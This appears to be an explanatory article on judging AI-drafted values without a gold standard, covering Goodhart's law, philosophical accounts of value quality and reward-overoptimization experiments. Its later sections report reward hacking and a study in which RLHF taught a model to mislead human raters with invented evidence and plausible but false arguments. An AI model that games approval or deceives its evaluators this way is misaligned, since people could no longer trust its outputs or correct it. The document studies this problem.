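# Measuring the Quality of AI-Drafted Values Without a Gold Standard

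## What goes wrong when human approval is the only test of AI-drafted values?

Organizations that build or govern AI systems often write down the values they want those systems to follow. A developer may train a model on a constitution, which is a written list of principles, and a citizens' group may want a statement of shared priorities on a contested question. Language models can now write many such texts quickly, and people then accept or reject them. Draft values are principles or priorities that an AI system writes for people to approve. Endorsement is a person's approval of a draft, given as a vote, a rating or a choice between texts. A ratifier is anyone whose endorsement helps decide whether the draft takes effect.

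Human approval is a natural test of AI-drafted values, since the people asked to ratify them are often the ones who will live with the result. However, the drafting system searches for text that ratifiers will approve, and it can find such text without producing better values. Value quality means how good a set of values is, as distinct from how much approval it wins. Philosophers dispute whether values can be better or worse apart from what people endorse, but the practical problem arises as soon as ratifiers can make mistakes by their own standards.

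### How drafting systems use approval

A well-documented example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024. It drafts statements of common ground on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A handful of people each write a short opinion, and a language model writes a batch of candidate group statements, 32 for example. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predictions as a ranked-choice election would and shows the group the winning statement. Members then write criticisms, and the system drafts again.

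The process uses approval twice. The developers trained the drafting model on statements that participants had rated highly, and the simulated election then picks out what this group will probably like. The process works by its own standard, since participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators. The researchers attributed most of that success to the simulated election.

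Drafting and rating can also repeat over several rounds. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a model acting as mediator drafts statements of at most 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) about a legislative proposal. AI agents standing in for lawmakers rate how well each statement represents their position. The statement with the highest average rating becomes the text for that round, and the feedback shapes the next batch. The procedure would be the same with human raters.

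In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) use a language model to condense people's stated reasons and values into a short constitution for AI. They call the result only a candidate, which the people concerned should still discuss and ratify. In their survey, the same participants chose which of two constitutions they preferred and judged how well grounded each one was morally, so the evidence about moral quality was also a form of human approval.

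Tessler and colleagues, who designed the Habermas Machine, acknowledge that they prioritized aggregating opinions fairly over evaluating their substance. They also warn that extending the method to large groups and optimizing for endorsement might produce short, bland statements with little content.

### What approval measures

Endorsement in these systems is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something nobody can measure directly. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives everyday examples, such as test scores for education, step counts for health, and citation counts for good research. Neth also grants that proxies have advantages, since true value is often too complicated to measure and people have to make decisions anyway.

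Some fields have a way to check the proxy. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites a 2016 study in which Gulshan and colleagues tested an algorithm for reading photographs of the retina by comparing its output with the judgments of ophthalmologists. Those judgments served as a gold standard, a measure that people accept as correct and use to check other measures. There is no accepted list of the right principles to score draft values against.

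Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how well it captures what it is meant to capture. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) connects poor reliability with random error and poor validity with systematic error. Asking more people to ratify the values reduces only random error. A poll of ten thousand people that finds 64 percent approval in March and again in April is very reliable, but it would be just as reliable if everyone were responding to the warmth of the prose instead of the quality of the values.

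*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the usual evidence that a measure is valid: it covers the whole concept, correlates with an external criterion, agrees with related measures, and does not track unrelated ones. Without a gold standard, the external criterion is missing. Agreement among related measures is still available, but *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* warns that several indicators may agree because they have the same bias. This shared error can make two bad measures appear to confirm each other.

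### Goodhart's law

A proxy can work well while people only observe it, then fail when they aim at it. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down when someone tries to use it for control. In the broader, popular version, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe how a proxy diverges from its target when developers train language models. Early in training, the outputs that score well really are better. As optimization pressure (how hard a process searches for high scores) grows, it pushes the model toward kinds of output that were scarce in the data that shaped the evaluator. Superficial features such as length or an authoritative tone can dominate the scores of these outputs. The resulting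 difference between proxy and target is called the Goodhart gap.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), and *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) still cites the division.

The regressional form comes from noise. If approval equals quality plus random error, choosing the most approved draft also selects for errors in its favor. Among fifty drafts of similar merit, the winner is probably one that ratifiers happened to read in a generous mood. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is fairly mild. Suppose quality and error follow independent normal distributions with variances Q and E. A draft whose approval is d points above average then has an expected quality d × Q/(Q + E) points above average. With equal variances, the expected advantage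 in quality is half the advantage in approval, and the most approved draft still has the highest expected quality.

The extremal form is more dangerous because the relation between approval and quality changes when approval scores are extreme. Plain wording may accompany clear thinking in ordinary drafts, while the most approved text is so plain that it rules nothing out.

The causal form arises when someone raises the proxy without improving quality. For example, a developer might notice that good, popular drafts mention consultation with affected groups, and tell the system to add such a passage. Approval then rises even though no one was consulted.

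In the adversarial form, an agent with different aims exploits the measure. A company that the values would constrain might learn which phrases ratifiers like and use them to disguise an exemption for itself. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this form with Campbell's law, the observation that people tend to corrupt social indicators once decisions depend on them.

A drafting system can open a Goodhart gap just because the proxy leaves something out. Only the adversarial form requires someone with an opposing aim. Neth examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which true value depends on several features, the proxy depends on only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. Maximizing the proxy then drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources used on those features could instead raise the ones the proxy includes. A 200-token limit on a statement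 forces similar trade-offs. If ratifiers notice warmth and clarity but never look for guidance on rare emergencies, a system drafting for their approval will cut the sentences on emergencies first.

Neth acknowledges that optimizing a proxy does not always do harm. In one of Neth's examples, total value is happiness plus beauty, and a process that maximizes happiness alone ends with a total of about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started with 3 units of each, but a slight gain for someone who started with 2 of each. Whether optimizing a proxy does harm depends partly on the starting point and on how low the neglected features can fall.

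### Three drafts and a rising score

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, constructs a small case in which optimization turns a useful proxy into a harmful one. Gans applies the case to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce highly scored outputs more often. Having a system write n drafts and keeping the most approved one has the same result, and the arithmetic is easier.

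Suppose a system can produce three drafts of a set of values. The careful draft has quality 0.9 and superficial appeal 0.2. The ordinary draft has quality 0.6 and appeal 0.3. The flattering draft has quality 0.4 and appeal 1.0. Each time the system writes, it produces the careful draft with probability 0.49, the ordinary draft with probability 0.49 and the flattering draft with probability 0.02. Ratifiers respond to a mixture of quality and appeal:

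approval = 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × appeal

- Careful draft: 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62
- Ordinary draft: 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48
- Flattering draft: 0.24 + 0.40 = 0.64

Before any selection, approval looks like an excellent measure. Over the drafts as the system generates them, its correlation with quality is 0.88.

Now the system writes n drafts and keeps the most approved. The flattering draft wins whenever it appears at all, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The ordinary draft wins only if all n drafts are ordinary, with probability 0.49ⁿ. The careful draft wins the rest of the time, with probability 0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ. Weighting each draft's scores by its chance of winning gives:

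expected approval = 0.64 − 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.14 × 0.49ⁿ

expected quality = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ

With ten drafts, for instance, the careful draft wins with probability 0.816, the ordinary draft with 0.001 and the flattering draft with 0.183. Expected approval is 0.62 × 0.816 + 0.48 × 0.001 + 0.64 × 0.183, or about 0.62. Expected quality is 0.9 × 0.816 + 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.183, or about 0.81.

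| Drafts written (n) | Chance that the flattering draft wins | Expected approval | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 19 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Selecting the most approved of n drafts improves quality at first because it filters out ordinary drafts. Quality peaks at four drafts, is slightly below that of a single unselected draft at nineteen, and falls toward 0.4 as n grows, while approval keeps rising. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Flattering drafts are too rare to noticeably weaken the correlation between approval and quality among unselected drafts, but when n is large, the selected draft is almost always a flattering one.

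Approval scores alone don't show when quality starts to fall. If the weights change slightly, to 0.62 for quality and 0.38 for appeal, the careful draft scores 0.634 and the flattering draft 0.628, so the careful draft wins whenever it appears. For 1, 10 and 100 drafts, expected approval is then 0.56, 0.63 and 0.63, while expected quality is 0.74, 0.90 and 0.90. An organizer who saw only approval would see almost the same modest rise under either set of weights, but after 100 drafts the expected quality of the adopted values would be 0.90 with the new weights and 0.47 with the original ones.

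The numbers are invented, and a small change in the weights reverses the result, so the example is not evidence that approval usually misleads. Measuring how often it does requires experiments in which the researchers know the true quality. The example shows only that an approval score can rise whether true quality improves or declines.

Stopping early would work if the organizer knew when to stop. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance and should therefore accept a limit on optimization as a matter of principle. The three drafts show the same difficulty. If the flattering draft is ten times rarer, with probability 0.002, and the remainder is split evenly between the other two, quality stays above its unselected level until n reaches 180 instead of 19, even though approval at ten drafts rounds to 0.62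 in both cases. A cautious limit would avoid the worst of the fall in quality, but it might also give up improvements from further selection, and choosing it well requires knowledge of quality that the organizer lacks.

Detecting the gap therefore requires a measure other than the approval that the system optimizes. The five main candidates are endorsement after longer reflection, expert panels' judgment, consistency checks, approval from people not involved in the drafting, and the results of deliberative experiments.

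## Can values be better or worse apart from what people endorse?

These measures can detect a Goodhart gap only if value quality is something other than approval. Philosophers disagree about whether it is, and most of their answers fall under moral realism, ideal-attitude theories, procedural views or simple subjectivism. To compare these views, suppose a town asks an AI system to draft principles for a chatbot that answers residents' questions about public services. One principle lets the chatbot pass those questions to "service partners", and 80 percent of the ratifiers approve the draft.

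### Four accounts of value quality

Moral realists hold that some values are better than others whatever anyone thinks of them. *The despair of normative realism bot* explains that non-naturalist realists also believe facts about value exist in addition to the natural facts that science describes. If realism is true, the town's vote is evidence about which values are better, but it can be misleading. Passing on the questions might be wrong even if every resident approved. Nobody can check the residents' judgments directly against the moral facts, so a realist has to collect several kinds of evidence and hope that their errors differ.

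Ideal-attitude theories base value on the attitudes people would have under better conditions. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, imagines each one vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. In the 1980s, Peter Railton based each person's good on what that person would want for their actual self if they had full information and reasoned without error. David Lewis asked in 1989 what people would value if they could imagine the options accurately. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, defines the idea for a single agent: something is valuable relative to that agent if, and because, the agent would have certain attitudes toward it after some process of idealization. The word "because" separates this view from realism. A realist can agree that well-informed people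 would recognize good values, but an ideal-attitude theorist holds that their approval makes the values good.

On Firth's version, any impartial person who knows enough can stand in for the ideal observer, so the town might be able to use a panel of outside experts. On Railton's version, what counts for each resident is that resident's own informed attitude, which an expert can only try to predict. Two well-informed residents might also disagree, and the town would then need a further rule for combining their attitudes.

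On procedural views, which include many forms of constructivism, good values are those that result from a fair procedure. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Jürgen Habermas, after whom the Habermas Machine is named, held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free and reasoned discussion. A town that took this view would ask who took part in the vote, what they knew and whether anyone could pressure them.

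A procedure can also serve as a definition of good values. *Learning values, or defining them?*, a forum post, argues that people who have no definition of the true values should ask whether a procedure is itself a good definition, rather than whether it will converge on them. One of its examples defines victory in an election as the official result. That definition is clear, but it makes tampering with the count a way to win. A town that defined good values as whatever its consultation approved would create the same incentive to tamper with the consultation.

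Simple subjectivists hold that values are good for a person if and only if the person now approves of them. On this view, the flattering draft in the earlier example would be the best of the three by definition, because it wins the most approval. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) objects that this makes everyone morally infallible, so nobody could make moral progress and reflection would have no purpose. A determined subjectivist can accept that consequence and say that attitudes change without getting better. But people who change their vote after second thoughts usually believe they have corrected a mistake.

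### Mistaken approval

On the first three accounts, the 80 percent could be wrong. The principle might violate a moral fact that the residents overlooked, they might reject it if they knew more, or the town might have left out the people whose questions are most sensitive. Even simple subjectivism, which identifies quality with people's attitudes, leaves room for a mistake, because a vote is only a record of those attitudes and can be inaccurate.

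Suppose the "service partners" include advertisers. Residents who voted yes were thinking of the bus company, and they already object to selling personal questions to advertisers, so their vote conflicts with their own view of what the principle allows. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains why such approval lacks authority. Someone who wants a thing only because they have a false picture of it wants what they imagine, not the thing itself. Someone who rejects all moral facts can therefore still object to approval that a drafter won by deception, or by vague wording that people misread. The town can check for this by asking ratifiers what they think the chatbot may do, explaining what the principle permits, and asking them to vote again.

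This check finds only mistakes about what a text does. Carlsmith describes eight people whose attitudes seem mistaken, but only one, Alfred, makes a straightforward error of fact. He wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. Betty supports a cause because she wants to impress a friend, and would drop it if she realized this. Denny is inclined to buy a $10,000 piano. He knows the money could save several lives, and would donate it if he imagined those lives more vividly. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she did not. A simple subjectivist has trouble calling Betty, Denny or Harriet mistaken, while an ideal-attitude theorist can do so easily if the appeal to ideal conditions is sound.

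### Objections to ideal attitudes

Critics in the 1990s doubted that one person could absorb the information these theories require. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), considered a judge who must compare all the lives a person could lead. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post that reconstructs the argument, distinguishes three ways of making the comparison. A judge who does not live the lives may miss what only experience can reveal. A judge who lives them one after another is changed by the early ones. In Sobel's example, someone who has experienced many first kisses can no longer experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone. A judge who forgets each life before starting the next avoids that problem, but may reach conflicting verdicts at different moments, and it is unclear how to combine them.

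In a review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Norlin (1995) summarizes two related objections by Connie Rosati. First, to appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of resolute insensitivity, an advisor would need a personality so changeable that they would have no stable character from which to prefer either. Second, an advisor might care about things that don't matter to the actual person. Someone who lacks empathy, for example, may see no reason to follow the wishes of an empathetic version of themselves.

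Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Both of Rosati's arguments also depend on the advisor knowing everything about the options, so they may not apply to a theory that requires only what the person is capable of knowing. *Against utilitarianism* finds a similar weakness in Sobel's argument, which assumes that the ideal judge must never err. It cites Stephen Campbell, who thinks a roughly accurate ranking is enough, since people accept rough rankings of ice cream flavors. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers the worry about alien advisors by counting people's ideals about who they want to become as part of their present motivation.

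The modest version is the useful one for draft values. The town needs residents who know what data leaves the chatbot, who receives it, and what happened in places with similar rules, not a resident who has lived every possible life. But someone still has to decide which facts are relevant, and that choice can bias the result.

David Enoch raised a different problem in 2005. He asked why someone who bases value on attitudes should care about ideal ones. People check a watch's battery because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, it would be right even with a dying battery. Similarly, if people's attitudes make things valuable, it is hard to see what is wrong with the attitudes they already have. Improving them makes sense if they are supposed to track a value independent of them, but that is realism. Enoch suspected that theorists idealize mainly to avoid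 implausible verdicts.

Sobel agrees that idealization brings facts into focus, but holds that these are ordinary facts about what an option would be like. Researchers who want to know which ice cream someone likes best might cleanse the person's palate and vary the order of the flavors, and they can do this without any view about which flavor ought to win. Enoch was not persuaded, and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Even if Sobel is right, the defense justifies only some ways of improving ratifiers' judgment, such as explaining a draft's consequences and helping them imagine living with it. It doesn't justify trusting people more because they are calmer or have thought longer, unless calm or time helps them understand the options.

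Carlsmith's objection is the most serious for measurement. Suppose a person who thinks of themselves as an altruist learns that a novel containing no falsehoods or errors of logic turns its readers into egoists. Before reading it, the person would call the change brainwashing, and afterward, insight. What is valuable for them therefore depends on whether their ideal self has read the novel, and there is no neutral way to decide that. The order in which someone reads books or meets people might matter just as much.

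Carlsmith considers three ways to choose among idealizations. A neutral standard such as full information doesn't settle conflicts between values that remain once all the facts are known. Using people's present preferences to choose the procedure puts those preferences beyond criticism, and many people have no settled preference about how to form their values. Letting the idealized self choose is circular, and it excludes very little, because someone manipulated into fanaticism may be grateful for it. Similarly, ratifiers whom an AI system leads through a long series of arguments may end up approving of both the draft and the way they came to approve it, so their satisfaction with the process is weak evidence that it improved their judgment.

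One reply is that different procedures might converge. Carlsmith allows this and adds that partial agreement would still be useful. Hardly any plausible idealized version of a person would devote their resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake even if those versions disagree about much else. An organizer could rely on verdicts that several reasonable procedures support and treat the rest as undecided. In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano suggests proceeding in small steps, each of which people would trust to choose the next. He presents this as a heuristic useful while there are obvious problems to fix, and warns that early steps can change the balance of power within a group. How much real people converge when they reflect is an empirical question.

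### Could anyone show that an AI judges values better than people?

If an AI system judged values better than people do, its judgments could serve as the missing standard. Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, argues that nobody could ever be confident that one did. People's value judgments are fallible, so an AI could surpass them without being perfect, but proving that it had would require a way to score both. Ordinary users' ratings are too fallible to provide one. Relying on wise people assumes that we already know who is wise, and a checklist of the features of good art or good conduct assumes a disputed view of what is good. Chess players, by contrast, have grounds to trust an engine that beats them, because chess has fixed rules that determine who wins.

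Taken strictly, the argument rules out too much, because it would also prevent anyone from showing that one person judges better than another, or that someone judges better at forty than at twenty. Prewitt compares people who let AI degrade their judgment to citizens in thrall to a demagogue, but nobody could recognize that kind of decline if comparing judgment were impossible. Prewitt says a "sure yardstick" is missing, but people often make reasonable comparisons with uncertain ones.

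Some comparisons are fairly easy. If an AI points out that "service partners" includes advertisers, and residents change their vote for that reason, the AI has judged the principle better by the residents' own standards. A long record of such corrections would be evidence that the AI is better at noticing what texts imply. It would not help settle a dispute over privacy and convenience where everyone already knows the facts.

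The strength of the argument depends on the account of value quality. It is strongest under realism, since nobody can check the moral facts directly, although realists can still test an AI on cases where they are very confident, such as cruelty for fun. An ideal-attitude theorist can treat the question partly as one of prediction. The AI could record in advance what it expects people to endorse once they know more, and researchers could compare its accuracy with that of people's own forecasts. This works only if everyone accepts the way people learn more and the AI doesn't influence it. On a procedural view that requires an actual discussion, an AI that perfectly predicted the outcome would still have no authority to replace the discussion. For a simple subjectivist, an AI can correct people about the text but cannot have better values than they do.

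Prewitt's warning about deference holds on any of these accounts. Suppose an AI agrees with people's independent answers on 70 of 100 questions about values. People then begin to rely on it and adopt its answers on 15 of the 30 questions where they had disagreed. Agreement rises to 85 even though the AI has not changed. A fair test therefore needs judgments that people made before the AI could influence them.

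The argument doesn't show that people judge values better than AI, because without a standard to measure against, neither can be shown to judge better. Prewitt still wants people to remain the authorities on questions of value. Prewitt's better reason for this is that people have to take responsibility for the values they live by, and handing over that responsibility would be harmful.

### Improvement without a fixed target

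Saarinen (2024), in *Value learning in the absence of ground truth*, rejects the idea of a single, unchanging set of human values for AI to learn. Saarinen thinks any general value will fail in some situation. For example, leaving a party early is usually fine, but not when it is your sister's bachelorette party. Saarinen looks for methods that let an AI act well and keep improving without a final list of values.

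One method comes from Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms, who doubt that anyone can truly compare two people's happiness. Alice and Bob both want the last cookie. Each estimates the ratio of Alice's stake to Bob's, where a person's stake is the difference between their best and worst outcomes. They take turns moving their estimates closer together until they agree, and the cookie goes to whoever has more at stake by the agreed ratio. If Alice starts at 2 and Bob at 0.5, they may settle on 0.8 if Alice makes most of the concessions, which gives Bob the cookie, or on 1.25 if Bob does, which gives it to Alice. The ratio they agree on is a convention that could easily have favored the other person. Saarinen also points out that two people could use this method to agree on robbing a bank.

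Richard Pettigrew's method combines the values of a person's past, present and future selves. In Saarinen's illustration, someone is deciding whether to save 15 or 10 percent of their income for retirement. The future, present and past selves rate saving 15 percent at 10, 6 and 3, and saving 10 percent at 4, 9 and 7. With equal weights, saving 10 percent scores higher, by about 6.7 to 6.3. If the future self gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, saving 15 percent scores higher, by 7.25 to 6. Pettigrew suggests considerations for setting the weights, such as how much a past self sacrificed, but no fixed rule. The method also has no way to exclude bad values, so if someone expects to become authoritarian, their future authoritarian values still count toward the decision.

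Saarinen prefers a proposal by Abram Demski because it aims at improvement and always leaves room for another round of revision. The proposal uses quantilizers, which pick at random from the top few percent of options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. This limits the damage when the score is flawed. People begin with several groups of question-answering systems that they consider safe, and a way to rank the members of each. They keep the top few percent of each group. A system drawn at random from one group then proposes a new group, a system from another group ranks its members, and the best-ranked members go forward. The cycle repeats until the groups stop changing.

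But a process can stop changing without having reached good values. Systems survive each round because other systems ranked them highly, so an error they share could persist through every round, and the final group would still approve of the process that produced it. This is the easy self-ratification that Carlsmith warns about. Saarinen acknowledges that people have to supply a standard of desirable behavior at the start, and everything later depends on that standard.

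Saarinen's party example is also weaker than it looks, because it shows only that simple rules have exceptions, which a realist can accept. Saarinen says that each situation has a right choice, but that no list of values always picks it out. If so, values can still be better or worse, and ratifiers can still get them wrong. This suggests judging a draft by the choices it would lead to in particular cases as well as by how its principles sound.

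### Which measures each account supports

An organizer can choose a measure without settling the philosophical dispute, because the accounts overlap in what counts as evidence. For example, consistency checks can expose a conflict between principles on any account that allows for mistakes, though consistent values may still be bad. The accounts differ on which measure bears most directly on quality and what could overrule it.

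| Account | Most direct measures | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | All five, as fallible evidence | Agreement counts for more when the measures are unlikely to share errors |
| Ideal attitudes | Endorsement after longer reflection; deliberative experiments in which people learn more | Expert panels can stand in for Firth's observer, but on Railton's version they only predict what each person would endorse |
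| Procedural views | Results of deliberative experiments | The procedure must be fair; held-out people can help show whether the result depended on who took part |
| Simple subjectivism | Present approval, including that of held-out people whom the values will affect | People must understand what the text permits; no other measure can overrule them |

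## What does the gap look like where quality is known?

Researchers can observe a Goodhart gap directly in settings where they know how good each output is. Some treat a large model's scores as true quality. Others use questions with correct answers, or write moral advice with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. In each case they decide what counts as better before anyone judges the outputs, so they can compare approval with quality without settling what makes values good.

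### A large model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to trace the gap in detail, but the human judgments they needed were too expensive, so they used reward models instead. A reward model is a language model that scores an answer, usually by predicting how much people would like it. The researchers treated one reward model, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), as the gold standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels.

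Each smaller model was a proxy for the gold model. The researchers optimized answers for a high proxy score and checked how the gold model scored them as the optimization got stronger. They used best-of-n selection, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning, which changes the answering model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising.

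To compare amounts of optimization, the researchers measured how far each method had moved the system from its original behavior. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the system favors answers it used to give rarely. For best-of-n selection, KL depends only on n (the logarithms here are natural ones):

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The distance d is the square root of KL. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the gold scores well:

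best-of-n selection: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

R(d) is the gain in the average gold score at distance d, measured in standard deviations of the gold scores. The constant α describes how strongly optimization improves the answers at first, and β describes how strongly further optimization reduces that improvement. The researchers estimated both constants from the data, separately for each method, and found that they vary with the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it.

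In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. With reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1). For best-of-n with invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 0.45 standard deviations when d = 1.5, which corresponds to about 25 answers. It falls to zero at d = 3, which takes about 22,000 answers because KL grows only with the logarithm of n.

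The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the gold scores well for up to 60,000. Optimization could reach higher gold scores when the proxies were larger or trained on more comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned very little, and training four times on the same comparisons was no substitute for having four times as many. A common safeguard, which penalizes the answering model for moving away from its starting point, only had the effect of stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that point.

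Gao and colleagues attributed the eventual fall mostly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. With normally distributed noise, the regressional form would only have slowed the rise. They did not expect the adversarial form, because they thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose. They warned that the formulas might fail for stronger systems.

One of the researchers' sample questions, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows a flaw in the gold standard. The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but the gold model was an imperfect imitation of people,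 and people's choices can differ from what they really want. The researchers name this second gap, between the gold model and what people want, as the main limitation of their design, and it matters more than the first for draft values.

### Other curves and larger datasets

Selecting by an imperfect proxy does not always make true quality rise and then fall. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a proxy that adds the same amount to every true score gets every score wrong but still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. Wahi also describes a gap that opened without any decline. A change to an AI system's instructions raised its explanations' pass rate with an automated judge from 23.1 to 80.0 percent because the system had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

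Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, distinguish four ways true quality may change as optimization increases: it may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They connect these patterns to how quality varies with proxy score at the two ends of the score range. If quality falls as scores rise at the upper end, heavy selection will eventually reduce true quality, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

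They also present a theorem that quality has at most one turning point under best-of-n selection, but this is too strong. Suppose the earlier three-draft example had a fourth draft with quality 1 that outscores the flattering one and replaces it once in every 10,000 attempts. Expected quality would then be 0.74 with one draft, 0.84 with four, 0.47 with a hundred and almost 1 with 100,000. Because quality rises, falls and rises again, even an organizer who could see it fall could not be sure that further selection would make it worse.

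In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and built a proxy that matched the true score except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true score. They compared best-of-n selection, which always takes the response with the highest proxy score, with a softer rule that favors high-scoring responses but sometimes picks others. When the reversal was limited to the top 5 percent, the softer rule earned about 10 percent more true reward once there were around 50 responses to choose from. However, they needed a sample of true scores to decide how soft the rule should be. They suggest getting these from a stronger but more expensive evaluator, but for values, nobody has an evaluator that others accept as correct.

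The decline also appears when there is no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fit these results, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. An organizer who corrects for one superficial feature that ratifiers like may therefore still have a gap.

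The 2022 experiments left it unclear how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that it grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is the amount of optimization allowed, measured as KL divergence. The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. Once K exceeds log M, the proxy provides no more information about quality, and further optimization risks exploiting its mistakes.

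Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could reach on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M accounted for 99.0 percent, so the exact form is less certain than the sharply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about a quarter.

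The researchers also added noise that changed about a third of the labels, and the pattern held, which is encouraging for anyone who collects votes from distracted or inconsistent people. But the noise was random and depended only on how close the two gold scores were, so the test did not cover errors that most ratifiers share. They have not yet tested the formula with human preferences.

### Tasks with correct answers

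An experiment can return to human judges if the questions have correct answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared people's judgments of a model's answers with the correct labels, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The training did not make the model better at the task, but it made people approve its wrong answers more often.

Suppose a model gives 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, and people approve 45 of the correct ones and 15 of the incorrect ones. After training, the model still gets 50 right, and people still approve 45 of those, but they now approve 25 of the incorrect ones. Approval has risen from 60 to 70 percent with no change in accuracy.

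When answering questions, the model had learned to mislead people by defending wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, consistent but untrue arguments, and subtle errors about cause and effect. Earlier work had used rewards designed to be easy to exploit, but here the problem came from ordinary training methods. The experiment is two years old, and its error rates are specific to the models and people tested. Still, it is the most direct evidence here that optimizing for human approval can raise approval of bad outputs, because it compares real people's judgments with correct answers.

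In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) show a larger drop in quality, but with a cruder proxy. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it only for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0 to 7.2 percent. Citations per answer rose from 0.06 to 0.61, and the average answer grew from 107 to 193 words. In checks during the first tenth of training, accuracy was already falling as the proxy score rose.

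After training, the model mostly stopped giving an answer in the required form, "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The share of responses with such a line fell from 90.0 to 10.9 percent, which accounts for the whole drop in accuracy, so it is not clear that the model became worse at law. In the roughly 35 cases where it did answer in this form, it was right 65.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.6 percent before training, but this sample is too small to show an improvement. On a smaller test set, accuracy among such answers fell, with only one of five correct.

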